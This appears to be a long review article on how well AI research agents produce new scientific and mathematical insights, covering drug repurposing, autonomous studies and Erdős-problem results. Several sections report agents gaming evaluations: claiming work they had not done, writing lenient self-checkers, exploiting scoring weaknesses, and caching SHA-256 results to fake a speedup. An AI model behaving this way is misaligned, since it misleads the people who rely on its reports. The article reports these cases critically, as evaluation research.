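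In one of four case studies, OpenScientist generated hypotheses about multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. According to a summary by Scripps AI Enablement, the hypotheses held up when researchers tested them on an external group of 162 patients. The researchers also gave the agent a randomised dataset as a negative control, and it rejected the patterns in that data. Randomising breaks the real relationships in a dataset, so any discovery there would have been false.

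Unlike the null models for Kosmos's individual claims, this control covers the whole process, including how the agent chooses which patterns to pursue. But one randomised dataset gives only a rough idea of the error rate. An agent that invented a finding in one in five randomised datasets would pass a single test 80% of the time. Twenty randomised datasets would give a much better estimate and would need no new patients.

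The other three case studies offer less evidence of new insights. In one, the agent took 40 minutes to repeat an Alzheimer's analysis that had taken people several weeks. In another, its model for predicting survival from blood proteins performed about as well as published ones. In the third, it proposed that tau damages neurons by changing the acidity of the compartments where cells break down waste, a hypothesis for a laboratory to test.

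### Robin and the retinal cells

In May 2026, *Nature* published one paper on Google's co-scientist and another on FutureHouse's Robin, two agents whose ideas had already been tested in the laboratory. Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, quoted by Clinical Laboratory International, saw in them "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step". Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) was less enthusiastic, and described the agents' hypotheses about whether a given drug would work for a given disease as largely straightforward.

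Robin searches the literature, proposes drugs and experiments, and analyses the results, while people do the laboratory work. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia, so the results reflect models from early 2025. FutureHouse asked it to suggest treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested enhancing phagocytosis, the process by which the cells that support the retina clear away debris.

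*When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes how one experiment led to the next. After researchers tested an initial set of compounds, Robin recommended a closer look at one of them, Y-27632, which blocks enzymes called ROCK. Sequencing the RNA of treated cells showed higher activity of ABCA1, a gene that helps cells export fats, which suggested, but did not prove, how the compound might work. Robin then proposed more candidates, including ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

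*Put the lab in the loop*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that ripasudil increased phagocytosis to 1.89 times the normal level in Robin's analysis and 1.75 times in a human's analysis. The estimated size of an effect can depend this much on choices in the analysis. Both figures may be too high, because ripasudil was the most potent compound tested, and the top result in a noisy comparison is usually partly due to luck. A repeat with new cells would probably show a smaller increase.

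Parts of the idea were already in the literature. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, screened compounds for their ability to increase phagocytosis in the same type of human cell. Other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, in which new blood vessels damage the retina. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, acknowledge the work on the wet form and claim only that Robin was the first to propose these drugs for the dry form because of their effect on phagocytosis.

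Some people on Twitter called Robin's idea of using ROCK inhibitors "obvious in retrospect". Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, told The Scientist that this was debatable, but that what counts is whether the idea helps patients. Seeming obvious in retrospect is weak evidence against novelty, because many good ideas do. An earlier paper proposing ROCK inhibitors for the same purpose would be much stronger evidence.

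The claim about treatment has become more modest. The 2025 preprint announced "a novel treatment", while the *Nature* abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), refers to "promising therapeutic candidates". The second description fits the evidence better, because the study did not test ripasudil in patients with the disease. The drug helped cells in a dish clear more debris, but this effect may not preserve patients' sight.

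### Leukaemia drugs from the co-scientist

In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested the co-scientist's drug suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed its 30 top-ranked drugs and chose five to test in the laboratory. Three of the five, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, reduced the survival of leukaemia cells.

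Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, looked very potent in laboratory tests on leukaemia cells. Its IC50, the concentration that cuts growth by half, was as low as 2 nanomolar (nM) in the leukaemia lines other than NOMO-1, and much higher in non-cancerous control cells. A lower IC50 means a more potent drug. But binimetinib had already been tested in a phase II trial in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, and the benefit was limited. The co-scientist suggested using it earlier in the disease instead. That may be a new proposal, but the idea of treating leukaemia with binimetinib was not new. The trial also shows that a drug can work well in cells and still have limited benefit for patients.

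The researchers also asked the co-scientist for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence in this cancer. Experts picked three from its list, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress. Gottweis and colleagues tested it three times on each cell line.

| Cell line | Type of cell | IC50 of KIRA6 |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 nM |
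| TK6 | Non-cancerous control | 180 nM |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 nM |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the non-cancerous control cells, but the results for the other cell lines are less encouraging. A dose of KIRA6 that halved the growth of HL-60 or MOLM-13 would harm the control cells more than the cancer cells, and the margin for NOMO-1 is tiny. The research goal was to find a drug that works particularly well on MOLM-13, the line on which KIRA6 did worst.

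The co-scientist sensibly rated the idea moderately new, noting that others had explored IRE1α as a target in this leukaemia, but not with KIRA6.

These success rates, three of five and one of three, are hard to judge without a baseline. One baseline would be to draw drugs at random from the same list of candidates and test them on the same cells, which is the laboratory equivalent of a null model. Some of these drugs would probably work too, because a drug that kills one kind of cancer cell often harms others. A set chosen by oncologists without the co-scientist would be a second useful comparison, because experts filtered the co-scientist's list before anyone tested it.

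### Liver scarring, with a human comparison

Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, did include a small human comparison. They asked the co-scientist how changes in gene regulation contribute to liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term injury. It proposed three drug targets. Gary Peltz, who led the study, chose two others from the literature.

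The team grew tiny liver-like structures, called organoids, from human stem cells. It gave them a drug at the same time as TGFβ, a signalling protein that causes scarring, at 50 nanograms per millilitre. Untreated organoids provided a healthy baseline, and organoids given only TGFβ showed the damage without any drug. Three types of drug already known to reduce scarring served as positive controls. The main comparison used more than 30 organoids per treatment, from at least three batches.

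Drugs against two of the co-scientist's targets blocked scarring without harming the cells. These were the cancer drug vorinostat, at 1 micromolar, and three inhibitors of a protein called BRD4, at 1 or 2 micromolar. The drug against the third target was toxic and did not reduce scarring, and neither of Peltz's choices worked.

Two of the co-scientist's three targets succeeded and neither of Peltz's two did, but five targets are too few to show that the co-scientist chose better. If two of the five were going to work whoever picked them, the co-scientist would have had both by chance 30% of the time. One of Peltz's targets had also reduced fibrosis in two mouse models, so its failure may be due to a difference between mice and organoids rather than poor judgement.

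The most quoted result is from Google DeepMind (2026), which reported that vorinostat blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring. The figure refers to changes in chromatin, the packaging of DNA that helps control which genes are active. TGFβ altered the packaging around 636 genes, and vorinostat lowered that number by 91%. The figure is easy to misread as a 91% reduction in scarring. A BRD4 inhibitor also blocked scarring, though it reduced the chromatin changes by only 43%.

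Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis. But they also cite earlier papers in which the drug made scar-forming liver cells less active in a dish and reduced fibrosis in rodents, so the main idea had already been published. They added a test in human organoids and a detailed account of how the drug changes the cells.

The organoids also contain no immune cells, which play an important part in liver disease. Because they were added together with TGFβ, the experiment tested whether the drugs prevent scarring. Most patients who need treatment already have scars, and a drug that prevents new scars may not remove those.

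### Where the cost now lies

These experiments took far more work than coming up with the ideas behind them. The liver study alone analysed images of 16,333 organoids and RNA from 613,826 cells. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a computer can often check a candidate answer in mathematics or programming at almost no cost, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

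In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to testing and checking. The survey does not show how many of the waiting hypotheses are worth testing.

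An inexpensive check beforehand can help a laboratory test many more true hypotheses in the same amount of time. Suppose a laboratory has 100 hypotheses, ten of them true, and has time to test ten. If it chose at random, it would test one true hypothesis on average. Suppose instead that it first checked all 100 against an existing dataset that the agent had not used, and that 80% of the true hypotheses and 5% of the false ones passed. About 12 would remain, eight of them true, so ten experiments would include six or seven true hypotheses on average.

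Testing a finding on new data requires a suitable dataset, and the newest ideas are the least likely to have one. For example, if no one has exposed human liver cells to a drug, there are no results to look up on how the drug affects them.

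## Whole studies by agents on open questions

When every experiment in a study runs on a computer, an agent can choose the experiments, run them and write the paper without waiting for a laboratory. Researchers can then judge a complete study rather than a single claim.

Some developers have sent such papers to conferences, and one conference, Agents4Science in October 2025, accepted only such papers. It took papers from any field as long as AI had done most of the work, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*. AI agents reviewed the papers alongside people, as the organisers explain in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025).

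An accepted paper doesn't show the attempts that failed. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports on four ideas tried with agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. Three failed, and Agents4Science published the fourth. Acceptance also depends heavily on luck. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two years in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun.

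### Questions from two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues used better-informed judges. They gave an agent the main question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agent could not find the researchers' answers online. The researchers, who had spent months on these questions, then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

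One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data has shifted away from what a model expects. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments, and web access.

The personas paper scored 2 out of 6, a "Reject", and the paper on data shifts scored 1, a "Strong Reject", despite competent engineering. The agents fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans only helped with a software bug, extended a deadline and asked the agents to rewrite unreadable drafts.

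The agents went wrong in how they tested their ideas. Both graders found the starting hypotheses similar to their own early approaches, and the personas paper got its best mark, 3 out of 4, for originality. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small datasets that they had often made up or picked by hand, and dropped them when the results were poor. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then argued in its paper that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

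A conclusion like that can mislead readers, because "nothing works" can look like a careful new finding when the agent has tried only a few things. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the built-in AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

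The personas agent produced one result that its graders found potentially interesting. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had no answer. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. They reran one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw most of the same failures, though this agent found a real dataset to work with.

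### Fifteen questions from national laboratories

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more questions and more models. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers that they believed nobody had published. One was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also set conditions that a good follow-up must meet, and the agents could read all these conditions before starting.

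Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, with no time limit. A paper had to pass an integrity check, include everything the task required, and meet the scientist's standard for success. None of the 135 papers did all three, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Many papers had more than one of these faults.

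Some false claims seem to have come from careless checking. In one study, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its scheduling program included them at only one. The agent then built a completion checker from the schedule instead of the plan, so the checker reported that all 41 scheduled runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent relied on this checker in later reviews. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 of the agents' runs by hand and found overly lenient self-checking in 58.

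| Model | Papers that passed the integrity check | Papers that met at least 90% of the success conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| The five other models | 0 of 75 | 0 of 75 |

The overall score was zero partly because a paper failed if it missed a single condition. GPT-6 Astra satisfied 83.6% of the conditions on deliverables and scientific success. If a task had 20 such conditions and they were independent, an agent with that rate would satisfy all of them only about 3% of the time. Some conditions were also clerical. For example, 128 papers came with inadequate files or records, such as a missing time-stamped plan. But 83 papers missed the scientific targets themselves.

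The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which also graded its own papers, so its lead may be exaggerated. To check the judge, Lee and colleagues asked scientists to criticise anonymised papers by three of the other agents. The judge agreed with all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, but with only 69% of the criticisms about scientific quality and impact that it could assess. In this test, the judge rarely missed a failure that an expert had noticed, but the test did not measure how often it found faults that an expert would have dismissed, so the figure of 114 could be somewhat too high.

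The research directions came from people, so these results show much more about how well agents carry out a new idea than about whether agents can think of one.

### Better scores from familiar methods

The agents in *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) could choose their own methods. The 36 tasks included speeding up programs and improving models. A program scored each result. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, made three attempts at each task, with 2 to 12 hours per attempt. Li and colleagues kept the best attempt for each model and task, which left 252 solutions.

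Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the solutions into eight categories. People reviewed every solution it had labelled novel and confirmed only three. The largest category, with 111 solutions, combined a standard approach with several other known techniques. Another 16 solutions exploited a weakness in the scoring.

In another part of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation that turns data into a short fingerprint. It calculated the fingerprint during a warm-up and returned the stored answer during the timed test, so its score rose sharply even though the calculation was no faster.

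The three novel solutions also used familiar parts, so in Boden's terms they are combinations. For instance, Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the picture was moving, which was not the usual approach to that task.

Three may be an undercount, because people did not check the solutions that Opus 4.8 had put in other categories. The tasks also rewarded only performance, so an agent had no reason to try something original when a known technique would work. The result is therefore fair evidence of how these agents optimise, but weaker evidence of what they would do if asked for new ideas.

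The most impressive results on the other side come from a system asked for new ideas. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, gave their agents 107 problems from papers accepted at leading AI conferences. The system lists the weaknesses of the best published method and generates ideas to fix them. Starting with the ideas that a novelty-checking agent scores highest, it tries each on part of a benchmark and moves the promising ones to the full benchmark. It then removes components one at a time to see which matter, and writes a paper.

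ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems (80%), with an average relative improvement of 25.2%. These are substantial gains on problems that specialists had recently worked on, and other researchers can run the code behind them.

A relative improvement can sound larger than it is, since cutting an error rate from 4% to 3% is a 25% improvement. The system also keeps adjusting its ideas until one beats the published result on the full benchmark, so part of the gain may come from fitting that benchmark. Human researchers often do the same. A test on new data would show how much of the gain remains.

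Even a confirmed gain may not come from a new idea, since most high-scoring solutions in the study by Li and colleagues did not. ScientistTwo's own novelty scores are not enough to establish whether the 86 methods are new, because automatic judges have agreed only weakly with scientists about novelty. Someone would have to compare the methods with earlier work to find out.

### Agents that had to persist

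The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on good hypotheses too early. Station, a research environment from *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026), is designed to prevent this. Six agents running on three models choose their own research directions, run experiments, and publish papers for one another to read. One agent can become a supervisor and make the others stay with a chosen direction for at least 60 turns. Every 50 turns, each agent must also review its own work as an outside expert would.

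Du and Chung gave the agents, which had no internet access, the questions behind three recent conference papers. They had already divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts, and they counted how many of these the agents rediscovered.

| Source of the question | Station | Codex, with several agents | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a game-playing network | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1% to 19.2% |
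| Patterns in language model outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4% to 37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0% to 11.1% |

All the systems had the same total time for experiments. The range for AI Scientist-v2 covers runs with each of Station's three models. Removing the supervisor and the self-reviews lowered Station's score on the planning question from 75.8% to 57.9%. This suggests that some failures in other studies came from how the agents were organised as well as from the models.

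These tests are held out, but the planning paper appeared in 2025, so the models may have trained on it. The same models recovered little of it in AI Scientist-v2, though, so memory alone is unlikely to explain Station's lead. Chung co-wrote the planning paper, and the team chose the questions and prepared the experimental materials, which may have guided the agents toward useful approaches.

Two other tasks had no paper to match. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a language model passes on a trait, such as a liking for cats, to another model through training data that seems unrelated, such as lists of numbers. The second model learns through a small set of added parameters, and the agents found that the trait passes on best when this set is of intermediate size. Other researchers reported the same result in a paper that came out after the agents' training data ended.

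The agents then found that a large set could also pass on the trait if they added parameters only to the model's early layers. Du and Chung know of no earlier report of this and call it novel. It may be a real new finding, though a narrow one. Du and Chung also cite a forum post by Lawrence Feng whose title states that a set of any size can pass on the trait, given the right learning rate and enough data. If so, the training settings may have partly caused the failure that the agents repaired.

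In the other task, the agents reduced a model's mistakes about images by halving the output of part of its last two layers. Correct answers rose from 28 to 35 out of 40. The work also closely matched a recent paper by other researchers.

Station's agents were much worse at choosing what else to study. An author of the planning paper rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. The author thought the proposals focused on minor details. Station has done better when progress has a clear measure. It has produced results new to the literature on five mathematical problems, according to *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026).

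### A society of 936 agents

The largest experiment, described in *A Society of AI Scientists* by Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors, let agents form something like a research community. Torres lists the paper as posted on November 19, 2026. The fullest account of its results outside the paper is *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026). Over twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude models. The project began with one laboratory and grew to five, then 35.

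People provided the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on small open language models, and shared them on a preprint server. They also exchanged about 9,500 messages and reviewed one another's work.

The agents had some better habits than many human researchers. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before the work was published. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, whereas human journals publish mostly positive results. The agents earned as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, which suggests that incentives can offset the reluctance to propose null hypotheses that Bao and colleagues found in language models.

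But the agents often misread their negative results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so many of these conclusions were unsupported. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. One group plotted thousands of errors caused by a limit on how often they could call a model, and presented them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

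### Reviews that run the code

One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Its referees read only the text of a paper. In a test, they caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, and the referees could not tell a disclosed limitation from a hidden flaw.

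Reading the code worked much better. When the referees stopped during an outage, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three waiting papers and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to work out. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own paper, found that answers had leaked into its test, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, a result that was no longer statistically significant.

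A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the data that came with the papers. Major criticisms overturned a paper's headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), and minor ones did so in 24 of 120 (20%). The referees' severity ratings were therefore useful but unreliable. The 49% covers only conclusions that a referee had strongly challenged, so it is not the failure rate for all 936 studies.

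In separate audits, agents recalculated main results from the saved output files and reproduced every one they tested. As in the Kosmos reports, the numbers were more reliable than the interpretation.

### Rigour scores and new concepts

The society's organisers compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models scored the papers out of 10 without seeing who had written them.

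| Quality | Agents' average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Claims that match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The rigour scores may also be unreliable because the judges read only the text. The same project tested 21 text-only judges on papers with scrambled words, and all of them failed this basic check. Such a judge may reward careful wording and detailed methods even if the code doesn't do what the paper describes.

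A second comparison found a much larger gap in novelty, this time in continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones. The organisers compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers from major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or type of problem, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. Most agent studies did no more than diagnose a problem in a test the agents had built themselves.

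Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents introduced "far fewer novel concepts". This finding fits the second comparison better than the first. Average scores can be similar even when the number of papers containing a new concept differs.

However, the second comparison exaggerates the gap, because conferences reject most submissions and favour work that seems new, and nobody had filtered the agent studies in this way. Of the 125 agent studies, 25 (20%) introduced something new. If a conference had accepted only about a quarter of the studies, or 31, including all 25 of these, 81% of the accepted papers would have introduced something new. This is an extreme case, as some of the 25 were probably weak in other ways. A fair comparison would include the human papers that conferences rejected.

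A paper can also introduce a new concept without offering a new insight, such as a benchmark that nobody needs. A study that shows why a popular method fails may change what experts do, even if it introduces no new concept.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different things. Nam and colleagues counted problems on which an agent beat a published method, while Li and colleagues counted solutions whose central idea was new. An agent that skilfully combines known techniques can do well on the first count and badly on the second. Results within a single study also depend on the threshold for success. In the test by Lee and colleagues, none of the 135 papers met every success condition, but 12 met at least 90% of them.

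The verdict on an agent's paper can depend on who or what judges it. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic tool, scored ScientistTwo's papers higher on average than papers accepted at two leading conferences. Kirgis and colleagues found this tool the most lenient of those their agents used. It recommended accepting early drafts of papers that experts later firmly rejected. ScientistTwo revises each draft until it satisfies a simulated reviewer, so its papers may be unusually well suited to automatic review. That could help explain their higher scores. Leniency alone would not, because the tool scored the human papers too.

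Experts are better judges, but they cannot review work as fast as agents produce it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of agents to make useful progress in several areas of science and not to stop. Within weeks, the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers estimated they would need months to review everything.

Newer models have improved quickly in some respects. In the test by Lee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 failed the integrity check on every paper, while Opus 5.5 passed on four. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six and GPT-6 Astra on 11. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Li and colleagues used even older models, so both studies probably understate how reliably today's agents do research.

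It is less clear whether newer models produce more new ideas, because nobody has repeated the novelty count with them. In the original count, the three novel solutions came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat-2.0, and none from Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest scores overall. Three cases are too few to show a trend, but they are no evidence that models with higher scores produce more novel solutions.

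## Mathematics, where a computer can check the proof

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found the answers to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open on a popular website. GPT-5 had done a good literature search, finding all ten answers in papers that were already published, but the announcement was easy to misread as a claim of ten new solutions.

The website belongs to Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, who began collecting Erdős's scattered problems in 2023. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe GPT-5's search in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) and explain that "open" on Bloom's site means roughly that a professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and didn't find one. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the site's 1,105 problems were labelled open.

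Despite such mix-ups, mathematics is the field where people can most easily separate the three conditions for a new insight. A proof checker, software that verifies every step of a formally written proof, can settle whether a result is true. A list of open problems gives a first test of novelty, because somebody has already looked for an answer, and of importance, because somebody thought the question worth asking before any AI system answered it.

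### What a proof checker settles

To use a proof checker such as Lean, a person or language model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. The checker accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules of logic, from axioms, definitions or results already proved. If the writer skips a step with the placeholder "sorry", Lean reports the gap.

Human readers are less consistent. In a Google DeepMind study of Erdős problems, five mathematicians graded an AI-written proof that relied on "standard comparison theorems" for one important step. Four accepted it, but the fifth thought the step was not rigorous enough, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

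A proof checker approves practically no invalid proofs, so an approved proof is reliable even if only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds.

But a valid proof can prove a different theorem from the one intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. If someone forgot this and wrote "a − b + b = a for all natural numbers", Lean would accept a disproof, since 2 − 3 + 3 would equal 3, even though the equation is true for ordinary subtraction.

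Something similar happened with a much harder theorem. In autumn 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five experts a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists mathematically. The committee held the proof back while it checked that the formal definitions matched the standard ones, and released it in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

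### The first 700 Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google DeepMind study. In December 2025, the team gave an agent called Aletheia all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia's verifier, a language model that reads proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, passed 212 answers as possibly correct.

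People then gave 200 of these a definite grade and found 137 fundamentally flawed, so the verifier had passed more than twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Of the other 63, 50 correctly answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often because the site had left something out or Aletheia had misread an ambiguous term. Some of these unintended questions were trivial. The remaining 13 correctly answered the question Erdős had meant.

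| How Aletheia dealt with the problem | Problems |
|---|---|
| First known solution | 2 |
| First known solution to one part of the problem | 2 |
| Own solution, but people later found an earlier one in the literature | 4 |
| Found a published solution | 5 |

At most four of the 13 were therefore new. The count had once been nine but fell as outside experts and then the public pointed to earlier work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, still gives an older split of five new solutions and eight already published. It also warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions found by searching the literature and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

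One of the rediscovered solutions solved a problem almost identical to a question in a 2012 contest to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another appeared in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem.

Feng and colleagues checked Aletheia's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had taken these four solutions directly from the papers. However, the underlying model might have learned them during training and reproduced them without credit, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". A proof checker can't detect this, because a copied proof is as valid as an original one. Searching the literature took the team longer than checking the mathematics.

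None of the four new results would justify a research paper by itself, and some were at the level of student exercises. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

Hobbyists ran into the same trouble. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a GPT-5.2 solution to problem 333 on Christmas morning 2025. Barreto believed this was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had solved the problem in 1977.

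Ten days later, Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, had a solution to problem 728. An AI tool called Aristotle verified the proof, and nobody could find an earlier one, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as minor and says it was solved with known methods. By July 2026, *From Solvers to Research* listed about two dozen cases in which AI had solved an Erdős problem largely unaided and someone later found comparable work in the literature.

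### New results on well-known problems

An obscure problem may stay on a list of open problems for years after someone has solved it. This is much less likely with a famous problem, because if hundreds of specialists have worked on it, at least one would probably know about a published answer. The label "open" is therefore better evidence that a solution is new when the problem is well known.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which had been well known since 1946. The model used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, it would have deserved acceptance "without any hesitation". Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version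 of another long-standing Erdős conjecture. Their work is good evidence that the model's result is important, because it shows experts doing something they could not do before.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It said it had given its model about 4,000 problems, so this time readers could calculate a success rate. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

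| Attempt | Problems tried | New full solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | 700 Erdős problems | 2, plus 2 partial | 0.3% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 Erdős problems with formal statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 from across mathematics | About 234, plus about 100 special cases | 5.9% |

The table probably understates the progress, because many of the October problems were far more important than the typical Erdős problem. One paper concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis holds that all nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The formal theorem is nine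 lines long and uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's library, which leaves little room for a mistake in the statement.

Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from AI, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and calls this unprecedented in the history of science.

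These results are new. Mathematicians had discussed the problems for years without an answer, so the October 2025 explanation, that the model had merely found an old paper, does not apply to them. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 October results, so AI is not succeeding mainly by finding counterexamples.

About 42% of the 372 October results came with a complete Lean proof. The rest depend on people to check them, and some had mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. An error in one paper can also affect others that rely on it. For example, a paper about which equations have solutions in fractions relied on two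 other results from the same release.

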